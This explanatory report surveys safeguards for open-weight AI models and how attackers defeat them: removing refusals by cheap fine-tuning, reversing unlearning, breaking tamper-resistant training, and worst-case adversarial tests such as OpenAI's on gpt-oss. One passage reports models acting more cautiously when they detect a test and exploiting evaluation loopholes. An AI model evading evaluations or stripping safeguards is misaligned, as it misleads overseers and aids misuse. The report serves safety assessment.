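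A safeguard that is ten times better than the alternatives can still take little computing to defeat. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Running 300 million tokens through a model of this size therefore takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one modern data-centre chip can do in less than a day. The experiment shows that this much training was not enough to restore the knowledge, but it does not show how much would be. An attacker would also have to find and prepare suitable text, which may well be a bigger obstacle than the computing for people who do not know the field.

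The filter failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the filtered models could then use it. Filtering removes facts but not the ability to learn from a document in the prompt, and a model without that ability would be useless for most work. Filtering also fails if the model has a search tool that finds the information. Most of the leading open-weight models are now built to use such tools, so filtering protects best when the missing information is also hard to find elsewhere.

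### Later results on filtering

Anthropic has reported a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This cut the model's advantage over random guessing on harmful questions by a third, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. The result supports the basic idea of filtering, though most of the advantage remained.

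Rathi and Radford (2026) found a stronger effect in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-level Data Filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced the unwanted ability just as much but did less damage to other abilities. Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. Their largest filtered model needed about 7,000 times as much computing power as an unfiltered one to reach the same level on medical text. This trend is encouraging because the obvious worry about *Deep Ignorance* is that its models were tiny compared with Kimi K3. But even the largest models in the newer experiment were far smaller than K3, and medicine is easier to pick out because it is a broad subject with its own vocabulary.

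Filtering the training data proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, however, according to a study by the company's own researchers that Casper and colleagues cite. The reason is hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to filter it. A weak filter would explain the result, as would a larger model's ability to piece together the filtered subject from the remaining data.

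Filtering training data may also be a weak safeguard for models trained on genetic sequences. Developers of some of these models exclude viruses that infect humans and related organisms. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the excluded knowledge, and that the filtered model already contained useful signals about dangerous properties. Viruses share much of their biology with the organisms that remain in the data, so the model had less to relearn.

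From results like these, Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering makes a more durable safeguard when it covers an entire domain of science or engineering. It works less well for niche topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. This seems plausible, because someone who wants to restore an entire domain has to teach the model a lot, while a narrow gap is easy to fill from its surroundings. (O'Brien and Casper helped write both this review and *Deep Ignorance*, so the review is not a fully independent judgement of that experiment.)

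Filtering can backfire when the aim is to remove a tendency, such as toxicity, rather than knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small models on different amounts of toxic text. The models trained on more of it formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made it easier to suppress later. Developers who want a polite model may therefore do better to keep some toxic text in the training data, but they should still filter out virology if they want the model not to know it.

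Filtering training data also has practical difficulties. Most filters work best in English and may miss hazardous material in other languages or in diagrams. A developer may not learn that its filter failed until the end of an expensive training run, and may then have to start again. Casper and colleagues also raise the possibility that dangerous abilities could emerge from data that looks harmless. Language models can sometimes infer a fact from hints scattered across many documents, and a filter that judges documents one at a time would miss those hints.

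### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Two Chinese companies recently filtered hacking-related data out of their training material. One of them, Moonshot, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. The Indian Express reported that Moonshot had removed cyber-related data while keeping the model's general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

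Moonshot tested the effect of the cuts by comparing the model with a similar version trained without them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a summary of the company's announcement, reports that the test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81.0%.

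The share of failures thus doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still solved far more of the tasks than K3, which had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the cuts, the new model would have improved on K3 by 57.2 percentage points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

An attacker can also try again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, a score of 81% within three attempts would imply a success rate of about 42% per attempt. Five attempts would then give a score of about 94%, higher than the unfiltered version managed in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and some may stay out of reach however often the model tries, so this calculation probably understates the effect of the cuts. Still, for an attacker who can test an exploit privately, much of that effect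 may be a somewhat larger computing bill.

The cuts look more useful when K3.1 Pro is compared with other open models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than that with the cuts, but without them it would have scored higher and given attackers a better tool for these tasks than V4.1-Flash. The 9.5-point drop could therefore matter quite a bit by the standard of marginal risk, even though a model that solves 81% of such tasks is clearly dangerous in absolute terms.

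These figures all come from Moonshot, and nobody had independently verified them at the time of the announcement. Outsiders cannot check the comparison because they do not have the version without the cuts. They can still measure how well the released model hacks, as the British and American government institutes did for K3. In those tests, published by NIST, K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Running the same test on K3.1 Pro would show whether its improvement on Moonshot's benchmark extends to a longer attack, where the model must navigate a network without a hint.

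Moonshot's method also differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*. According to Maier, the company removed security data from mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final tuning, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Moonshot mostly avoided teaching the model more, which is much cheaper than starting again but gives less reason to expect lasting ignorance. The company's results don't show how quickly fine-tuning would restore the lost 9.5 points.

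Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, released its Hy4 model on 4 November with a similar restriction. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company limited the security training to defensive uses, such as finding and fixing flaws, and excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. The company's own specialists then found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent also said that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier.

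These conclusions are harder to evaluate than Moonshot's pair of scores. "No higher risk" depends on what the model is compared with, and a model could pass because the filter worked or because it was never very good at hacking. Tencent promised to publish a safety report with the weights, which should help if it includes the scores and a comparison with a version that lacks the restriction.

Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the Hugging Face model card for an earlier version of Hy4, lists security experts among the staff whose work shaped the training data. That work may have been purely defensive, but if it was not, restrictions on the final model will not affect copies of the preview.

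### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Someone trying to make a pathogen more dangerous needs specific facts about particular organisms. Much of this information is in specialised papers with distinctive vocabulary, which a filter can recognise, and most users would never miss it. Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program that triggers the mistake and work out why the first attempt failed. Debugging takes largely the same skills, and it is one of the main things people buy these models for.

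Defenders and attackers both start by finding a flaw. A programmer who reports one often includes a proof of concept, a small program that shows the flaw is real. Tencent mentions proof-of-concept work as a priority in Hy4's defensive training. It makes sense to teach defenders this skill, but writing a proof of concept is also a step towards an attack.

Maier reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training. The company traced the rise to security content scattered through general data and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. After it removed both, the model was still far better at hacking than K3, presumably because it had become a better programmer. For the same reason, Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an open problem for filtering.

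Hacking skills are probably also easier to relearn than biological ones. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so someone with enough hardware could train a filtered model automatically by having it attempt exploits and rewarding the ones that succeed. In biology, that feedback requires laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive and can kill the person doing them. A hacking model can also look up what it lacks, because software companies publish descriptions of the flaws they have fixed. The GLM-5.3 attacks on Firefox started from this kind of public information.

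A developer could filter more aggressively, removing most low-level programming along with the security material. The model would then be worse at maintaining and defending operating systems. Tencent's exclusions already cover testing systems for weaknesses, which companies hire people to do on their own networks. Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that understood the attack on their systems, and a heavily filtered one might have been unable to help even if it didn't refuse.

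Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told the journalists Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect". That is a fair assessment for less skilled attackers, but Moonshot's own figures suggest that the method, though cheap, does little to stop a well-funded team.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training is the most common built-in safeguard. After pre-training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for refusing. This makes the model more likely to refuse similar requests, but it does not reward the model for forgetting the answers, so the knowledge remains.

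This makes refusals cheap to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. Because the model was closed, OpenAI could have blocked the fine-tuning job, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do once the weights are released.

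People can also remove refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened models' refusals, and Tse and colleagues list this as a separate risk of open release. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its records could end up with one that answers questions about suicide methods. Any company that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards, even if the developer's results were good.

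Some open-weight models refuse very little even before anyone removes their safeguards. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or attack networks when government testers asked.

Refusals are still worth having, because most people use a model without modifying it, and many of the people a refusal protects are not trying to get around it. If the person in distress in Klyman's example gets a concerned reply and a helpline number, it does not matter much that a skilled programmer could have made the model respond differently.

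### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to get the benefits of filtering without retraining the model from scratch. The developer takes a finished model and adjusts its weights to remove a chosen body of knowledge while keeping the rest. In general, it minimises a quantity of the form

*L* = *F* + α*R*

where *F* is high when the model still has the unwanted knowledge, *R* is high when its other abilities have suffered, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to that damage.

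*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an influential method for suppressing hazardous knowledge in a model, along with a set of multiple-choice questions on such knowledge. When a model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. The method trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed random pattern, while ordinary text produces activations close to those of the original model. Afterwards the model does little better than guessing on many of the hazardous questions, and about as well as before on general ones.

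Scrambling a model's response to a subject may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested leading unlearning methods and could undo them within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps. The experiments used different models and data, so the ratio is not exact, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

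In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) helped explain the failure by training a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. Even when the imitation was very good, a little fine-tuning restored the old ability. A model can therefore behave as if it had never learned something while still retaining it, so testing its answers cannot establish that unlearning has worked.

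They got around this by training a fresh model on the outputs of the unlearned one. The new model picks up the behaviour but not the hidden knowledge, because it never had access to the old weights. A version that needs less computing starts from a damaged copy of the old model, and the more damage the developer does first, the more durable the result. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting of this version matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing. They also tested it on hazardous knowledge. For a company with a model the size of K3, even 60% of the cost of retraining would be an enormous bill for a safeguard, though it might be worth paying if the company already planned to train a smaller model on the larger one's outputs.

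Another approach doesn't require developers to find every hazardous document. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a model for a dangerous subject. Documents labelled as hazardous changed only that part during training, and the researchers deleted it at the end. Unlabelled documents on the same subject tended to affect the reserved part as well, so the method coped better with labelling mistakes than filtering did. Restoring the removed knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as with the activation-scrambling method. A developer could also train once, then keep the complete model for vetted users and publish the reduced one. However, the experiment used a small model trained on Wikipedia, so it is too early to rely on the method for a frontier release.

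### Training against tampering

Tamper-resistant training builds the attacker into the training process. At each round, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model to restore a harmful ability, and measures how far they get. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well next time. The quantity to minimise becomes

*L* = *R* + β*A*

where *A* is the harmful ability that remains after the simulated attack, and β is the weight the developer gives to resisting it. This is much more expensive than unlearning, because every adjustment requires the developer to run at least part of an attack.

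In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier ones had failed almost immediately. Within months, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, some as minor as a different random starting point, could defeat the safeguards. The models had learned to resist the attacks used in their training, but a real attacker can use different ones.

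Tamper-resistant training may still work. A developer could simulate a wider range of attacks, though that would make training even more expensive, and the list would never be complete. Filtering has an advantage here because the developer doesn't have to guess the attacker's method. Whatever technique attackers use, they have to supply the knowledge the model lacks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. A claim of tamper resistance means little unless the developer states how many steps, how much data and which kinds of attack it tested, because "resists fine-tuning" could mean withstanding 16 steps or 10,000.

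### When users keep the old model

Even a perfect safeguard covers only the model version that contains it. In November 2022, the British company Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, after filtering sexual images out of the training data. Many users complained and stayed with version 1.5, which had come out a month earlier with much less filtering.

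The filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, which made the new model worse at drawing them. Stability AI relaxed it in version 2.1, about two weeks later. The company had also replaced the component that interprets prompts, and users found that the replacement was worse at imitating particular artists. No one can therefore say how many people stayed with 1.5 because of the missing sexual images and how many stayed for other reasons. Version 1.5 remained popular for years. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory was still urging sites to stop distributing models based on 1.5 that lacked safeguards against making sexual images of children.

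People who wanted sexual images had good reason to keep using the old Stable Diffusion, since the new one was worse at making them. But a hacker has little reason to keep using K3, which solved 33.3% of Moonshot's tasks, when its filtered successor, K3.1 Pro, solves 81%. Moonshot's cuts will therefore affect many of the people they are aimed at, but only because they left the new model so capable. If Moonshot had pushed its score below 33.3%, hackers could have gone back to K3 or to DeepSeek's model. Filtering a new model can only limit how much its release adds to what attackers can already do.

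This favours filtering early, before a developer has published a model with the dangerous ability. There may still be time to do this for biology, at least for the most specialised knowledge, but people have already downloaded older models with hacking abilities.

### What each safeguard is good for

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know which attackers each safeguard will stop. The answers below assume that the attacker has the weights and enough hardware to fine-tune them.

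| Safeguard | Can be relied on to | Cannot be relied on to |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Protect ordinary users of an unmodified copy | Stop anyone who fine-tunes the model or downloads an altered copy |
| Unlearning after training | Lower the chance that an unmodified copy gives hazardous answers | Survive more than brief fine-tuning |
| Tamper-resistant training | Resist the attacks the developer simulated | Resist attacks it did not simulate |
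| Filtering a broad scientific domain | Make restoring the knowledge much slower than with other safeguards | Help when the information is in the prompt or a search result |
| Filtering hacking material | Reduce the gain in hacking ability from a new release | Keep a strong coding model from hacking |

When deciding whether to release a dangerous model, it seems reasonable to assume that refusal training won't stop skilled attackers. The same assumption applies to unlearning and tamper-resistant training, unless outsiders have tried hard to break them and failed. Filtering the training data deserves some credit, but only for the protection the developer has measured after fine-tuning the finished model and giving it the search tools an attacker would have.

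Developers can combine the methods. A model with filtered biology data and ordinary refusal training would refuse most casual requests, and a skilled attacker would still have to teach it a lot. An attacker who supplies the missing papers is harder to stop, because changing the weights can't remove those papers from the internet. Filtering will therefore help most with knowledge that scientific journals and databases also restrict, and least with hacking techniques that anyone can look up.

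## Testing the model with its safeguards removed

Developers usually check a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. A high count is weak evidence that an open-weight model is safe, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused to answer a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, so it scored zero. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

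Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how they got the second result. They ran the first detailed worst-case test of an open-weight model, to find out what it could do once a capable adversary had removed its safeguards and trained it for harmful uses. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

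### Deciding who the attacker is

To test a worst case, testers have to limit the attacker's skill, budget, data and tools in advance. An attacker with unlimited money could train a dangerous model from scratch, whether or not OpenAI had published anything. If testers set the limits as they go along, they can stop as soon as they get a reassuring score.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open model by what the best-resourced misusers could get out of it, since they can pass an altered copy on to everyone else. OpenAI assumed roughly this kind of attacker, with skilled engineers, relevant training data and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss but could train a finished one much further. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for a data-centre chip, $1 million buys 500,000 hours. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take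 less than a day on one chip, so a developer could truthfully claim to have tested fine-tuning after spending about a twenty-thousandth of that amount.

The attacker's tools matter too. A test without a web browser, for example, would give filtered training data too much credit.

Testers also have to choose the tasks. They use substitutes, such as finding the mistake in a harmless laboratory procedure, because they can't ask a model for a weapon and then try it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main methods: automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful help, and trials that compare people who have access to the model with a control group. In one trial it cites, people with access were about four times as accurate as the control group. Such trials come closest to measuring what a model adds, because a model can score well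 on an exam and still give advice that a novice can't follow. But they are slow, and a developer could hardly run one for every altered version of a model. OpenAI used automated tests.

Finally, the testers have to choose which other models to compare the model with. A score of 60% on questions about pathogens means little unless the testers know how well people could do with a model that is already available to download.

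### How OpenAI attacked its own model

The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. Its scores on general science questions held up. They then trained it for biology and for hacking, using the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on a mix of public and private data. For hacking, they used 264 exercises from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players break into deliberately flawed programs to find hidden text. The researchers kept the professional-level exercises for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

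They compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

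The training raised the biology scores substantially, partly by removing refusals and partly by making the model more capable. Even so, gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and only one point above it on the fourth. It was also still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss had a small, uneven lead over the other open models. It did about as well as Kimi K2 on the practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, and slightly better than DeepSeek's model at finding errors. Its lead was clearer on a new test built from 52 procedures that biologists had used in their own laboratories and that nobody could find online. The unaltered gpt-oss also beat the other open models on that test, so the malicious training does not explain the lead.

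SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests. SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, also gave the researchers feedback on the study.

*Deep Ignorance* helps explain why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Half of a large dataset may be enough to learn most of the subject, and *Deep Ignorance* used a much stricter filter.

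The malicious training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model may have improved slightly on the professional exercises, but o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss. On five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on these general skills.

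An attacker could make up for some of this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts against a company's live systems would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company considered two questions before release. The first was whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the company's own advanced training methods had not achieved this. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. On most tests, another open model already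 scored at or near gpt-oss's level. These findings contributed to the decision to publish, though OpenAI also considered other evidence.

The study is fairly convincing about gpt-oss as it stood in 2025, because few attackers could have trained it better than OpenAI. The comparison with other open models may overstate the added risk, since the researchers did not give those models the same malicious training. However, outsiders can't easily repeat the work, because OpenAI kept the altered models private and described its methods only in outline. That was sensible, but readers have to trust OpenAI's account of how hard it tried.

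### Inkling and the "no worse" standard

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar exercise for Inkling and Inkling-Small, which the company released in 2026. Four outside organisations had early access. Scale AI looked for ways to make the models break the company's rules, and Handshake AI tested how they responded to vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. None of the four found abilities that would meaningfully add to the risk from existing open models. Those that examined safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

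Thinking Machines then fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests. The altered versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add materially to the risk those models already posed.

This was a milder attack than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes removing the refusals, but not training the models to be better at biology or hacking. Its results therefore apply better to an attacker who wants a compliant copy of Inkling than to one who can spend a million dollars improving it. Its post also gives conclusions without scores, so readers can't see how close the comparisons were.

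The "no worse" standard tests marginal risk, which makes sense for a model with mid-range capabilities. But two models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous if one is much easier to use. Thinking Machines says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities more accessible.

### Tests by outsiders

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without the developer's cooperation. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on hacking and on areas of biology that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI found the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and refused none of the tasks. SaferAI ran the model through the hosted service, where a provider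 can add filters or serve a degraded version. Since nothing blocked the tasks, filters can't have lowered the scores much, but a private copy might still perform differently.

The US government's CAISI avoided this uncertainty by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. To rule out errors in its set-up, it first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten technical tasks that involved developing an exploit. This makes SaferAI's result less surprising, because although GLM-5.2 refuses some requests, an attacker can describe a hacking task without mentioning a crime.

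GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, but fewer than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, which included a DeepSeek V4 model and Kimi K2.6.

CAISI did not remove any model's built-in safeguards, and it calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. When it measured ability, it switched off the closed models' service-level safeguards. DeepSeek has a similar rule for testing its own release candidates. A worst-case test of an open model has to remove the built-in safeguards as well.

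To compare models that have not all taken the same tests, CAISI uses a statistical method from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them. CAISI used this method to estimate a score of 32% for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of 285 hacking exercises, only some of which the model had tried. The score for GLM-5.2 was 39.3%. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, so it may be inaccurate for a model that is good at one kind of hacking and poor at another.

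Kimi K3 attempted the attacks that the British and American institutes set it, so its average of 17 out of 32 steps on the simulated network mostly reflects its ability. Removing its refusals would probably not have raised that average much. The same is true of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused but complied when AISI asked again. But better tools, or further training on network attacks, might improve either model's results.

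Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 originally refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, but refused only 6% of them after Anthropic altered its weights.

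GLM-5.3 also produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview succeeded 6% of the time, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits when open models look dangerous, but anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and check most of these results.

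### Reading the scores

A reader needs four scores to judge an open-weight model on any one test. The first two rows below describe an invented model, and the third uses CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2.

| Test | As released | Safeguards removed | Best other open model tested | Best closed model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model, biology | 5% | 48% | 45% | 60% |
| Invented model, hacking | 30% | 34% | 20% | 55% |
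| GLM-5.2, hacking exercises | 39.3% | Not tested | About 32% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |

In biology, removing the safeguards raises the invented model's score by 43 points. The original model could answer many of the questions but refused to, so anyone who based a decision on the 5% score would badly underestimate what an attacker could get. The gain in hacking is only four points, which could mean that the model rarely refused or that the testers did not train it well. Testing one version without refusals and another with extra training, as OpenAI did, helps to distinguish between these explanations.

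The gap between the altered model and the best other open model is an estimate of marginal risk. The invented model leads by 14 points in hacking, so its release would give attackers something new. Its three-point lead in biology may be noise. If the test has 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about seven. Detecting a three-point lead with reasonable confidence would take roughly 2,100 questions. The comparison is fair only if the testers also removed the other model's safeguards. If that raised the other model's biology score from 45% to 50%, the invented model's lead in biology would disappear.

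So far, people can use the best closed model's abilities only through a service its developer controls. If an altered open model scores nearly as well, publishing its weights would make similar abilities available without monitoring or account bans.

Comparing new models with other open models also permits more risk over time. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that scores three points above the best existing one, the best score rises by 30 points, although no single release looked important. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk too. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would have stood out among open models in the summer of 2026. By November, GLM-5.3 was one of twelve open models with which a developer compared its new model, Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full list). The developer rated Beam's effect on biological,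 chemical and hacking risks and on loss of control as "Limited".

### How a worst-case test can mislead

A worst-case test shows only what the testers managed to achieve. Tse and colleagues say that simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound on misuse than ordinary testing does, but a better attacker could still exceed it. OpenAI's researchers admit that they had little training data and fairly simple tools, and that they did not try putting back the documents their filter had removed. If the score was still rising when training stopped, a larger budget would probably have produced a more dangerous model.

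Besides fine-tuning a model, an attacker might merge it with another model, delete parts of it or edit its weights directly. Casper and colleagues found that no existing toolkit covers the full range of attacks and that results can depend heavily on the settings testers choose. They worry that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards that withstand the few attacks everyone tries.

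Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, both of which can distort the results. A model that behaves more cautiously when it detects a test will seem safer than it is. Training that rewards success on dangerous tasks should reduce this problem, because holding back then lowers the reward, but it may also encourage cheating. OpenAI blocked solution websites, which dealt with the most obvious kind of cheating. Testers can find other kinds by reading records of how the model reached its answers.

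A model's weights stay the same after release, but the software around them improves. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes the security company Semgrep's test of how well AI systems find a common flaw that lets users see other people's data. The score combines how many flaws a system finds with how many of its alarms are correct. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding tool at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own system, with a workflow designed for the task, scored 53% to 61%. Differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap, and Semgrep has a product to promote, but the result suggests that a good workflow can matter more than the choice of model.

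A test run in the week of release may underestimate what the model can do a year later. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after material changes, including changes to a model's tools. For a published model, the new result comes too late to affect the release, but the developer can still use it to warn defenders and to help decide about the next model.

Who does the testing also matters. OpenAI and Thinking Machines each wanted to publish their models, and each chose the simulated attacker and interpreted the results, even though a weak attack would have helped the case for release. Outsiders are more independent but may lack the developer's training system and budget. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows how much a specialist company can do with public weights, including tests on multi-stage attacks and open-ended research into flaws in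 real targets. For an unreleased model, outsiders depend on the developer for access, which also affects their influence and independence.

Some developers do give outsiders access. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, reports that the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory had early access to evaluate the model. The Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus and the security company Orange Cyberdefense tested its offensive hacking abilities. A developer that runs its own worst-case test could let outside testers work with the altered model under secure conditions. They could check the developer's scores and try to improve on them, which would show whether the developer's attack had been serious.

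## Setting the threshold for release

A developer that has tested a model with its safeguards removed still has to decide which results rule out publishing it. An absolute threshold rules out publishing any model with a certain capability, whatever other models can do. A relative threshold depends on marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to what people can already get. Suppose a new model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and three models on Hugging Face could already do the same. An absolute threshold would rule out publishing the new model, but a relative one might well allow it.

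Most absolute thresholds contain a comparison too. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the High level in biology means meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. That baseline is fixed, whereas a developer that compares its model with the best open model of the day uses a baseline that rises every few months. Some laws instead set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to danger.

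### The marginal-risk method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, sets out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. This section illustrates the steps with GLM-5.3, which turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

1. Describe the threat, including who would attack whom and how. Here, criminals attack Firefox users who have not yet received a fix.
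2. Estimate the risk without open models. Skilled people could already write such attacks by hand, and some could get help from a closed model.
3. Examine the existing defences. Firefox normally updates itself, so attackers have only a short time to act.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds. The $1,000 means little until someone compares it with the price of a human expert, or of a closed model that might ban the account.
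5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty, such as whether criminals have the hardware to run the model.

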